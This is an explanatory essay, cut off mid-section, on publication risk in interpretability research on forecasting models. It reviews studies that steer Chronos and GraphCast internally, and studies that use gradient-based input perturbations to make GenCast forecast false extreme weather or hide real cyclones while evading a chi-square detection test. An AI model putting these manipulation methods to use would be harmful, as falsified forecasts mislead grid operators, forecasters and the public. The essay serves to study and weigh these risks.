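# Dual-Use Risk and Disclosure Norms in Interpretability Research on Forecasting Models

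## Forecasting models, their internals, and why publication is a question

A forecasting system consists of a model and the data fed into it, and it predicts future values or events, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, the track of a hurricane, or the chance that a government falls before spring. Many of these models are now neural networks. Their builders design the training process, which then produces the calculation that turns input into a forecast. Nobody wrote that calculation down, and few people can read it. Interpretability is research into how a model's internal activity produces its output.

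A finding of this kind is dual-use when people can use it for harm as well as for its intended good purpose. If a researcher reports which part of a demand model drives the evening peak in its forecasts, an engineer can use the report to find a fault, but someone else might use it to cause one. Disclosure is the choice of what to release, to whom and when. In coordinated disclosure, a computer security practice, a person who finds a software flaw first tells those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay. Differential publishing is a looser idea that matches the audience of a result to its risk, from a few trusted readers to everyone. Whether either approach suits a finding about a forecasting model's internals depends on what the finding lets a reader do.

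### Three kinds of forecasting system

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly electricity demand. Utilities and retailers used to train a separate model on each set of records. A time-series foundation model is pretrained on many kinds of series and can forecast a new one without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's model of this type, which is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. *Charging up* (Smith), a vendor's account of its own customers, reports that the American utility NextEra Energy is deploying TimesFM 2.5, a Google model of the same type.

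Researchers still dispute how good these models are without tuning. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, had Chronos-2 forecast California's demand a day ahead from past records alone. Its average error was 2.72%, against 3.08% for the best of four models they had trained on the California data. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports untuned errors from 7.7% to over 14%, far too high for running a grid. The two papers use different error measures, and the second covers individual solar and wind sites, so part of the gap probably comes from harder targets.

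AI weather models predict the state of the atmosphere from past states, without solving the physics equations that conventional models use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which serves the weather services of 35 countries, put one called AIFS ENS into operation in July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Each run produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. The physics-based system still runs alongside it. In the United States, the National Hurricane Center uses a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), forecasters there blend it with other models before informing the public.

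Language-model forecasters read text and give probabilities for future events. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley built one that searches for news articles on a question, prompts a language model for several probabilities, and combines them into one. They tested it on questions from forecasting platforms, which are websites where people post probabilities for events such as elections or wars and receive scores for accuracy. It was a research system, and no public agency depended on it. Errors in such a system would affect the platforms' readers and anyone who trades on the probabilities.

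### Inside a demand forecast

A grid operator in California might use Chronos-2 to forecast demand for each hour of the next day. The model receives past data on hourly demand, temperatures in several regions, and solar and wind output, along with weather forecasts for the next day. For each hour, it outputs a set of quantiles. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the level that demand should stay below nine times in ten.

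Chronos-2 has 120 million weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Its internal activity is the much larger set of numbers it calculates anew for each input. According to Ansari and colleagues, the model cuts each series into short stretches, turns each stretch into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Some layers mix information across time within one series. Others mix information between series at the same moment, so a rising temperature can raise the demand forecast.

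A feature is a pattern in that activity that stands for something recognisable. For example, a hypothetical "heat feature" might grow strong whenever a hot night comes before a hot day. Such a feature will rarely correspond to a single number, because networks appear to pack more features into a layer than the layer has numbers, with each feature active only some of the time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the superposition hypothesis. It is the reason for the field's most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features out of thousands and then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. In *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026), the autoencoders rewrite 1,024 numbers as 8,192 possible features, of which at most 64 may be active at once.

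An autoencoder loses some information, sometimes a good deal, when it reconstructs a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite one with 16 million features that, when inserted into the language model GPT-4, reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers also name features by guessing what they represent from the inputs that activate them.

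A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out one step of the calculation. In the example, it might run from the heat feature in the temperature series, through a layer that mixes series, to a pattern in the demand series that raises the evening quantiles. Researchers test this explanation by ablation, which means setting the heat feature to zero, letting the rest of the model run, and comparing the new forecast with the old one. If the evening peak shrinks, the feature helped produce it. Steering uses the same access to push the output in a chosen direction. Tripling the heat feature should produce a forecast with a higher peak, even though the weather data have not changed.

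Interpretability researchers treat control as part of understanding a network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control and better network design. Under this definition, a successful finding is meant to be usable, which makes it dual-use.

Ablation and steering both need white-box access, which means having the model's architecture and weights. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs, for example through a paid online service. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use the same two terms to describe what an attacker knows. Open weights, which anyone can download, give white-box access to a copy of the model but not control of the copy running in the operator's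 control room. If the operator has trained that copy further on its own records, its weights also differ slightly from the public ones.

### Scoring a forecast: the CRPS

Researchers need a way to score forecasts that give a range of possible values before they can say that an ablation damaged one. They usually use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It is the average distance between a value drawn from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast: CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where y is the outcome and X and X′ are the draws.

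Suppose that California's demand at six in the evening turns out to be 30,000 megawatts. Three forecasts would score as follows.

| Forecast (megawatts) | Average distance from outcome | Half the average spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 for certain | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 29,000 or 31,000, equally likely | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 27,000 or 33,000, equally likely | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

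For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast spread modestly around the right value scores better than a confident wrong one, and a very widely spread forecast scores worse than either. The CRPS is a proper score, which *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) defines as one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast distribution matches the true one, so forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting probabilities other than those they believe.

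The CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast, such as kelvin for temperature or megawatts for demand, so a rise of 500 megawatts after an ablation may be modest for California but implausibly large for a village. The rise also shows only that the forecast got worse, not whether it moved up or down, which is the first thing someone hoping to push a forecast would want to know.

### What there is to publish

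Arguments about publication go wrong when they treat "the research" as one object. At least four separate things can go out, alone or together.

A forecasting model's release may include its weights. Amazon has put the weights of Chronos-2 online, with the code that runs them. A release may also document how the model was made. ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*, a public model card, lists the data and years used in training.

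A general method is a way of studying models, such as the procedure for training a sparse autoencoder. It applies equally to a language model and a demand model, and it contains no information about either.

A specific finding is a claim about one model. It is a circuit-level finding if it concerns which features or components cause a behaviour. For example, Mishra reports that removing feature 4616 in encoder block 11 of an earlier Chronos model did the most damage.

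Researchers may also publish the code that acts on the finding, a script that loads the weights, locates the feature and sets it to a chosen value. Strictly speaking, the script adds no knowledge, but it saves a skilled reader some work, and an unskilled reader may be unable to use the finding without it.

How useful each is depends on the others. The number 4616 is a position in Mishra's autoencoder and has no meaning in Chronos. A second autoencoder trained on the same model would generally number its features differently. A reader who has only the paper must either obtain Mishra's autoencoder or train a new one and search for the feature again. With open weights, anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can run that search, whether or not the finding was published.

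### How harm could follow

Someone could distort a forecast by altering the model's inputs. Forecasts depend closely on their inputs, so even random errors can make them worse. When Kaljevic and colleagues gave Chronos-2 perfect forecasts of the next day's temperatures and of solar and wind output for California, its average error was 2.47%. The error rose to 5.65% when they added random noise with a spread five times the typical error of a simple statistical forecast. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to cause a large or specific error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could deliver one by intercepting data on its way to the model or by planting false records among the data, which is called poisoning. They list financial manipulation and misallocated infrastructure among the possible results.

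Someone could tamper with the model by changing its weights or the program that runs it, or by offering a doctored copy for download. Steering the operator's own forecast is a form of this tampering. Tampering requires a break-in, an insider or a careless download, and someone who has got that far may have simpler ways to do damage, such as overwriting the forecast.

Someone could exploit a decision that relies on a forecast without touching the data or the model. Google Cloud (2026) announced that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is deploying Google's WeatherNext 2 weather model to help predict demand. In Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, the utility's finance chief says that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast changes the utility's needs by roughly 100 megawatts and, on the coldest winter day, can cost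 up to $100,000 an hour on the spot market, where utilities buy power at short notice. A trader who knew that a utility's model underpredicts demand after a sudden cold snap could buy power beforehand and sell it when the utility came up short. No security measure would detect this, and the trade might well be legal.

The last route is capability gain, which involves no attacker. Research meant to explain models can also make them more capable, and Sharkey and colleagues count better training and inference among the field's aims. It is hard to see who would object to a more capable demand model. The worry comes from general-purpose AI, where some people think faster progress is itself dangerous. Among forecasting systems, it applies most directly to language-model forecasters, because they run on general-purpose models.

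All of these routes are possible without interpretability research. Traders could exploit errors in demand forecasts long before sparse autoencoders existed. The risk from a publication therefore depends on its marginal uplift, which is how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. Suppose a paper reveals the heat feature in the California model. An attacker who wants an inflated forecast already knows that hot weather raises demand. If the weights are open, the attacker can also calculate how the forecast responds to a small change in any input without knowing that the feature exists. The paper might help the attacker change the data more subtly, or it might add nothing. If the target is a private model, the attacker can do less without the paper, so the paper might add more, provided that its findings about the public model also hold for the private one.

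Defenders often understand little about how these models work. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist whom Meszaros interviewed, calls AI weather models a "black box" and says that forecasters do not know why they get a forecast right or wrong. Utilities have a similar complaint. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI outputs that utilities cannot audit are holding back wider use. Forecasters and utilities would have to spot a manipulated forecast, and an unpublished finding reaches them only if someone sends it to them directly.

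## What researchers have found inside forecasting models

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions researchers ask about a model: whether its internal activity contains certain information, such as the position of a storm; whether a particular component causes a particular behaviour; and what exact procedure leads from the input to the output. Studies of forecasting models have mostly answered the first question. A few have answered the second, and the third is still open. Anyone who wants to use a finding to change a forecast needs an answer to at least the second.

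### How a sparse autoencoder works

Two lines of algebra describe the most common kind of sparse autoencoder:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer of the forecasting model produces at one place or moment. For the weather model GraphCast, h has 512 numbers. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset, b, from h and multiplies the result by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each possible feature. The main GraphCast study used 4,096 features. TopK keeps the highest scores, 32 in that study, and sets the rest to zero. The scores it keeps, z, are the strengths of the active features.

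The second line rebuilds the original activity. Each column of D is a direction, a list of 512 numbers that describes how one feature appears in h. The autoencoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the 32 results and adds back the offset. Training adjusts W, D and b until ĥ is as close as possible to h over a very large number of examples. Nothing in this process refers to storms or seasons, so researchers have to look for those afterwards.

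The match between ĥ and h is never exact. The remainder, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, and an experiment can go wrong if the researcher handles it badly. Suppose that a feature has strength a and direction d, and that a researcher wants to change its strength by a fraction γ. A clean edit leaves everything else in the layer as it was, including the error:

h′ = h + γad

With γ = 0.5 the feature becomes half as strong again. With γ = −1 it disappears, which is an ablation. A cruder ablation removes the feature from the reconstruction and passes only the reconstruction on to the next layer:

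h′ = ĥ − ad = h − ad − (h − ĥ)

This takes out the feature and the reconstruction error together. If the forecast then gets worse, either loss could be the reason.

### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. Repeating this step 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. The model represents the globe internally as 40,962 points, and 16 layers pass information between them. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) ran GraphCast on 40 years of past weather and trained autoencoders on the activity in layer 8.

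Many of the resulting features had a recognisable pattern. Some were active over deserts in the early morning or over rainforests during the day. Two rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. Others followed the layout of the model's own grid of points and had little to do with weather. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features mostly marked out fixed regions of the globe, but they also had daily and yearly rhythms because the weather data have them, so a seasonal rhythm is weak evidence that GraphCast has learned anything.

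MacMillan and Ouellette used a stricter test to search for a cyclone feature. They took maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones and tested how well each feature alone identified the points inside them. They scored the features by F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the feature flags, and which is 1 for a perfect detector. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, while the best single number in the layer scored 0.01, about as well as guessing. A score of 0.48 is far from perfect, but a high score is hard to reach when cyclones cover only about one point in 10,000.

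The autoencoder did not always have such an advantage. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, a single number in the layer scored 0.30 without an autoencoder. For blocking events, in which a weather pattern stalls, no feature scored above 0.1.

MacMillan and Ouellette then tested the effect of changing the cyclone feature. They started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, while the storm was rapidly strengthening, and scaled feature 3243 up or down by 5%, 10% or 50% at every six-hour step. As in the clean edit above, they kept the reconstruction error in place, so the edit changed nothing else in the layer. The more they strengthened the feature, the stronger the forecast winds and the lower the central pressure became, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Forecasts of other cyclones responded similarly. This is good evidence that the feature affects GraphCast's forecasts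 of storm intensity.

The 50% increase produced a runaway storm that broke the laws of physics. In the other runs, Ida kept roughly its original path and faded after landfall. The wind and pressure around the eye stayed in the balance that meteorologists expect, at least for moderate edits. A forecaster looking for physically impossible results would probably catch the runaway storm but miss the smaller changes. MacMillan and Ouellette are less sure why the forecasts stayed so realistic. The feature may represent a cyclone in some detail, or the later layers may correct an unusual input.

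### One feature or many?

A single "cyclone feature" is partly a product of the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (October 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues used the same method but trained five autoencoders from different random starts on each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

In the main autoencoder for layer 8, feature 613 matched the cyclones' positions best, with a typical F1 of 0.51, while the next-best feature scored 0.20. Across the five autoencoders for that layer, however, the best score was as low as 0.35 and the lead over the second feature as little as 0.03, so in some of them two features tracked cyclones about equally well.

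Liu and colleagues also measured how widely information about a cyclone is spread across features. For each property of the storm, they calculated each feature's share, p, of the total score, and from these shares an effective number of features, N = 1/Σp². N is 1 if one feature has the whole score and 20 if 20 features have equal shares. In the main autoencoder, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the shape of the pressure field and 703 for intensity.

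The last number is compatible with the Hurricane Ida experiment, in which changing one feature was enough to change a storm's intensity. Liu and colleagues counted features that rise and fall with intensity but did not change any of them, and they write that the results "establish correspondence rather than use". One feature can push the intensity up while hundreds of others follow it. Feature 3243 is one way to change GraphCast's storms, and probably not the only one.

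From layer 8 onward, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. In earlier layers, the best feature matched the current position at least as closely as the future one. The model seems to form its forecast around the middle of the network, though Liu and colleagues did not trace how information moves between layers.

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its design as well as its random start. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, studied SONNY, a small weather model with 20.5 million weights, using two autoencoders with 1,024 possible features each. One had a standard design, and the other gave each feature its own learned response curve, so that the feature could stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise steeply in unusual conditions. The standard autoencoder used 566 of its features, and the new one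 used 975.

Both autoencoders learned a feature that followed Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. Only the new one learned a feature centred on western Europe during the record heat of June 2019, while the closest match in the standard version lay over the Middle East. Cheon reports that changing single features moved SONNY's temperature forecasts by up to 3 kelvin, mostly in the regions where those features are active. Training each autoencoder took about four hours on one graphics processor, so a reader with the weights could repeat the search without a large budget.

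Researchers can also look for directions without an autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026), Tempest, Bevlich and Craig released a tool that finds the directions along which GraphCast's activity varies most in a chosen region. When they chose the Sahel, they found a direction whose global pattern resembled a map of humidity. They describe their case studies as preliminary, and they did not test whether changing the direction changes the forecast.

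### Does every feature in Chronos matter?

The main study of features in a time-series foundation model makes a stronger claim than the weather studies, on weaker evidence. Mishra removed features from Chronos-T5-Large, an earlier Chronos model with 710 million weights, and tested it on ETT, a standard set of records from electricity transformers. The features came from three layers of the encoder, the half of the model that reads past data. Removing one feature at a time made the forecasts worse in all 392 trials. Mishra concludes that the model uses every tested feature and cannot recover the lost information from the others.

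Mishra also removed features cumulatively, up to 64 in total, or 200 in a larger run on the final layer. A higher CRPS means a worse forecast.

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS, one feature removed | Largest rise, one feature removed | CRPS from start to end of cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 (early) | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Block 11 (middle) | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
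| Block 23 (final) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| Block 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

In the final layer, removing any single feature made the forecasts worse, but removing 64 together improved them. Mishra suggests that some features in this layer help with other kinds of data but worsen forecasts on ETT.

Reconstruction error is a simpler explanation. Mishra describes setting a feature to zero, rebuilding the layer's activity from the remaining features and putting the result back into the model. This is the cruder ablation described earlier, and Mishra mentions no step that restores the error. The paper then compares the result with the original model rather than with a model running on an intact reconstruction. If the code follows this description, all 392 rises include the effect of the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and they could all be positive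 even if most of the features did nothing.

The larger run on block 23 fits this explanation well. Each of the 200 features appears to be worth almost exactly 2.37 points, yet removing all 200 together makes no difference. These results are hard to explain by the features themselves, but they make sense if the untouched model scores about 1.2, running it on a reconstruction adds about 2.4, and the 200 features add almost nothing. This is an inference from the published numbers. One more run, with the reconstruction in place and no feature removed, would settle it.

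The objection does not explain the result for block 11. Removing a feature there raised the CRPS by 1.26 or less in half of the cases, so an increase common to all the features cannot account for a rise of 38.61. A few features in the middle of the encoder probably matter a great deal, but how much is uncertain. Removing 64 features together raised the score by 22.71, less than removing feature 4616 alone, although Mishra's selection method should have included feature 4616 among the 64. Perhaps the losses partly cancel out, or perhaps the scores are noisy. Mishra used only four sampled forecasts for each stretch of data and acknowledges that the statistics are limited.

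Mishra does not say what feature 4616 responds to. Mishra labelled only 17.2% of the features across all the layers, based on their correlations with artificial series. The most common label in block 11 was a sudden upward shift in level, so Mishra describes the middle of the encoder as a detector of abrupt change. In *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to read properties of a series from each layer of Chronos. The probes could already read trends and level shifts by the second layer, but frequencies were hard to read at any layer. These results differ somewhat from Mishra's, but both studies can be right, since a model may have information early and use it later. The shortage of level-shift features in block 5 may also be a result of the labelling, since Mishra labelled only 5% of the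 features there.

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) measures the effect of reconstruction separately from the effect of features in a smaller model. Yıldırım trained one-layer versions of PatchTST, a neural network that forecasts time series, on eight standard datasets. Running the models on intact reconstructions changed their error by between −1% and +3.3%. Making the ten most active features for each dataset five times stronger then moved the forecasts by only about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

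Yıldırım also found that an autoencoder with eight times as many features preserved the forecasts hardly any better. If the layer had packed many hidden features into a small space, as in the superposition hypothesis, the larger autoencoder should have helped. These results are hard to compare with those for Chronos because PatchTST is tiny and the most active features need not be the most influential. Still, they show that a forecasting model can work well without any single feature that strongly controls its output. Someone trying to manipulate such a model would gain little from a list of its most active features.

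### Steering with h + λS

Steering does not require an autoencoder. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, steered Chronos and MOMENT, another open time-series foundation model, in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They generated two groups of artificial series, for example flat lines and waves, and recorded the activity that each group produced in every layer. For layer i, they took the median activity for the waves and subtracted the median for the flat lines. The result, Sᵢ, describes how "wave" differs from "flat" in that layer. While the model was running on a new series, they added a multiple of this difference:

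hᵢ ← hᵢ + λSᵢ

The number λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose one of the numbers in h has a median of 0.2 for flat lines and 0.9 for waves. The matching entry in S is then 0.7, and with λ = 0.1 the edit adds 0.07 to that number. Wiliński and colleagues found that Chronos needed a λ of about 0.1 and MOMENT about 1. They had to edit every position in the series, since editing only one was not enough.

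With these edits, Chronos forecast a wave or a rising trend from perfectly flat past data. Adding two differences together produced a rising wave. In a test on real data, the researchers changed MOMENT's output for normal heartbeats to resemble its output for abnormal ones. They judged most of the results from plots of simple artificial series, so the paper shows that the method can add a shape to a forecast but gives little evidence of how precisely it can control one. Separately, the researchers used their analysis of the layers to make the models faster, which is a capability improvement.

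The hurricane edit multiplies the strength of an existing feature, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive and its strength is zero. It could strengthen Hurricane Ida but could not create a hurricane over a calm sea. The formula h + λS adds a fixed amount whatever the input, so it can produce a trend even when the input has none.

### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains some information, but not that the forecast depends on it. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested for both in nine time-series foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. They generated pairs of series that were identical, including the random noise, except for one property, such as the slope of a trend or the speed of a wave. Because they knew the formula behind each pair, they also knew how the two futures should differ.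 They then tested whether a probe could recover the property from the model's activity, and whether the forecast changed as it should.

Researchers scored both the probe's estimate and the model's forecast against an ideal observer who knows the formula. Across seven properties and nine models, the probe reached more than 95% of the ideal score in 42 of 63 combinations. The typical forecast, however, changed by only 0.46 of the ideal amount. The contrast was starkest for trends. Probes recovered the slope almost perfectly in eight of the nine models, but in three of those eight, a steeper past produced a flatter forecast. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 did much better on trends, with responses of 0.91 and 0.92, but their responses to waves were only 0.64 and 0.46.

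The pattern partly held when Yang and colleagues added artificial trends and waves to real data. On records from electrical transformers, the probes still worked well, but the typical response to a trend was in the wrong direction. On electricity consumption data, the typical response was close to correct when the trend was strong enough. A model may therefore handle trends poorly in one application but not in another.

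Yang and colleagues then calculated, for each case, a small change to the model's internal activity that should produce the correct forecast. These edits worked almost perfectly, with a typical response of 1.00, so the models could produce the right forecasts but often did not when the input changed. Real inputs changed the models' internal activity in directions almost unrelated to the edits that worked.

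Yang and colleagues state that a working edit does not establish that the model naturally uses the edited direction. For example, adding a trend direction to Chronos could make the forecast rise even if Chronos does not use that direction when it sees a trend. The researchers found effective edits in every model, including models that respond to real trends in the wrong direction. The effective edits also fitted into a small number of directions, but this is weak evidence of a neat internal structure. When the researchers shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the inputs, the edits needed the same number of directions in 51 of the 63 cases.

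Someone who wants to manipulate a forecast may not need a direction that the model naturally uses, as long as the edit works. Yang and colleagues calculated their edits from the model's weights and a target forecast, without finding or naming any feature. They also tested edits that skip this calculation for each input. A single fixed direction, similar in kind to λS, achieved a typical response of 0.23, while a formula that adjusted the edit to the model's current activity achieved 0.58. Steering with one published direction may therefore add a rough shape to a flat line but fall well short of a precise change.

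In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) found a similar gap on data from real computer systems. They studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements such as network delays and disk use, which engineers call observability data. They first compared probes on Toto's activity with models trained directly on the raw data. The probes were better at predicting how often the system took its measurements, with an F1 of 0.77 against 0.63, but worse at predicting the number of variables in a series, where they scored 0.47 against 0.96. Without this comparison, the probe results would have suggested that Toto had learned something in both cases.

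The researchers then tried to make forecasts more erratic by blending the internal activity from a very erratic series into the activity for a calm one. The output of a probe trained to predict erratic behaviour changed as expected, but the forecasts were not consistently more erratic than with activity from a random series. A related experiment on MOMENT also changed the probe's output without consistently changing the forecast error.

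These results only appear to conflict with those of Wiliński and colleagues, who edited every layer and added a clean pattern taken from artificial data. Mavani and colleagues worked with messy real data and changed Toto only in the last of its 12 layers. Either difference could explain the weaker effect. Together, the studies suggest that steering works for simple shapes and strong edits, and that it won't necessarily work for every property a probe can detect.

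### Features, but not yet circuits

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes software tools for this kind of research, sets out the usual test for a circuit, called faithfulness. The researcher switches off everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. This is much more demanding than removing one feature and seeing the forecast get worse, which shows that the forecast depends on the feature but not that the feature is enough to produce it.

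By this standard, the GraphCast study has found one part of a possible circuit. To complete it, researchers would have to show which earlier features activate feature 3243, which weather data activate those, and how later layers turn the result into winds and pressures. They would then have to switch off the rest of the model and check whether the circuit still predicted cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette don't claim to have done this, and call the feature a building block for future work on circuits. GraphCast also keeps separate activity for the points on its globe and for the 327,660 connections between them, and the study's autoencoders covered only the points.

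The time-series studies are no further along. Mishra names circuits as a topic for future work. The Wiliński and Yang teams show that changes inside a model can alter its forecasts, but neither team maps the steps the model normally takes to produce one. The lists of features are also incomplete, because Mishra could not label more than four-fifths of the features and new autoencoders produce new lists.

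Someone who controls the running model can use this research to strengthen a storm in a GraphCast forecast or add a trend to a Chronos forecast. No study yet explains a forecasting model well enough to predict, from its mechanism alone, which real inputs would fool it. Such an explanation would be more useful than the current findings to an attacker who can only influence the data, and to an engineer defending against that attacker.

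All of these studies concern models that forecast numbers. Language-model forecasters instead run on general language models, in which researchers have already found some circuits. The review quoted at the start of the section lists circuits for tasks such as detecting a repeated sequence or identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. Those tasks are very different from reading ten news articles and estimating a 30% chance that a government will fall. Even a complete circuit for that judgement would describe only part of a system like the one from Berkeley, which also searches for the articles and combines several answers. A person could change the system's forecasts by altering either of those steps, without changing the language model.

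## Changing a forecast by altering its inputs, with and without the model's weights

The edits to GraphCast and Chronos worked because the researchers controlled the running model. Few attackers would have that control, but some might be able to change part of a model's input data, such as the readings from one satellite or a group of electricity meters. How much they could change the forecast this way depends heavily on whether they have the model's weights.

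### Why weights help

Suppose that a model takes n numbers as input and produces one forecast, f(x), such as tomorrow's temperature in London. If someone adds a small change δ to the input, the forecast moves by roughly

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each g is a gradient, which is how strongly the forecast responds to a small change in that input. Anyone with the weights can calculate all n gradients together, using the same procedure that developers use in training. This takes about as much compute as running the model a few times.

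Random changes to a model's inputs mostly cancel out, because some push the forecast up and others push it down. An attacker who matches each change to the forecast's gradient for that input makes them all push the same way. With n inputs, this moves the forecast about √n times as far as a typical random change of the same overall size. GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, takes in more than 5 million numbers for each moment of weather, so the formula gives a factor of over 2,000. The formula is accurate only for small changes, so the real advantage will differ. The gap between random and matched changes explains how a model can cope well with faulty sensors and still be easy to manipulate on purpose.

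In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to two weather models to try to push forecasts for chosen places to chosen values. They had both models' weights, and using gradients generally worked much better than trying many random changes and keeping the best one. Larger changes brought the forecast closer to the target, but they also made the altered data look less like the original and caused forecast errors in places that weren't targeted.

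### False hurricanes in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested how far an attacker with GenCast's weights could move its forecasts. They picked 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random date in 2022 for each. They altered the weather data from two days before that date to try to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain at the site. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was further from normal than a threshold based on the top 1% of past deviations.

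Imgrund and colleagues kept the noise they added very small, capping it at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Background error is the error in the recent short-range forecast that weather centres correct with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Where its standard deviation is 1 °C, the cap is 0.0025 °C.

At this cap, the attack raised the forecast wind by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C, or the rainfall by 221 mm in 12 hours. The added wind alone is about as strong as a weak hurricane. Much less noise, about 0.08% for wind and temperature and under 0.05% for rain, was enough to push the forecast past the threshold for extreme weather.

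The researchers could also hide real disasters. They removed the rain from a forecast of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. When they tried to hide the European heat wave of 2006, the attack lowered the predicted temperatures too far. GenCast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned.

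Imgrund and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", but their experiments limited the size of each change rather than the number of values changed. The attack could alter values all over the globe, each by a tiny amount. Changing 0.1% of 5 million values would mean altering only about 5,000 of them, perhaps by a lot. The figure of 0.1% probably comes from the noise levels of 0.05% and 0.08% that were enough to produce an extreme forecast.

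The researchers also compare the attack to tampering with a single satellite. About 100 weather satellites feed the European forecasting system, so they reason that an average one accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error, and they set their cap well below that. This is a reasonable estimate of how much noise one satellite could add, but it doesn't show that a satellite could add the particular pattern the attack needs.

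### Could forecasters detect the attack?

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect the extra noise with a chi-square test, which checks whether data vary more than they should. They assumed that the defender knew the normal amount of variation exactly, which no real weather centre does. Even with this advantage, the test detected only 3.07% of the attacks on wind, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on rain. Two older attack methods needed more noise to produce an extreme forecast, and the test detected them at least 95% of the time in five of six comparisons.

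Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, but their evidence is narrower, because the chi-square test measures only the total amount of variation. It does not measure where the changes are or how they fit together, either of which might reveal an attack.

### From the grid to the satellite

The biggest gap between this experiment and a real attack is that the researchers altered the finished grid of weather data. A real attacker would have to alter observations before the weather centre combines them with its short-range forecast and data from many other sources. This combining step, called data assimilation, weights each source by its expected error and could weaken or scramble the attacker's pattern. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their noise cap allows for this, but they did not run the attack through an assimilation system.

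They also acknowledge that the attack needs GenCast's weights, which are public, as are those of most leading weather models. They add that it would have to continue over time, because weather centres issue new forecasts every few hours and the next one might correct the false hurricane. The attacker would also need a good copy of the centre's grid before the centre uses it, because the changes have to be calculated for a particular state of the atmosphere.

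Data assimilation may not remain an obstacle, because some researchers are building AI weather models that take in raw observations directly. An attacker with the weights of such a model could calculate gradients for each reading.

### Smaller regions and longer tracks

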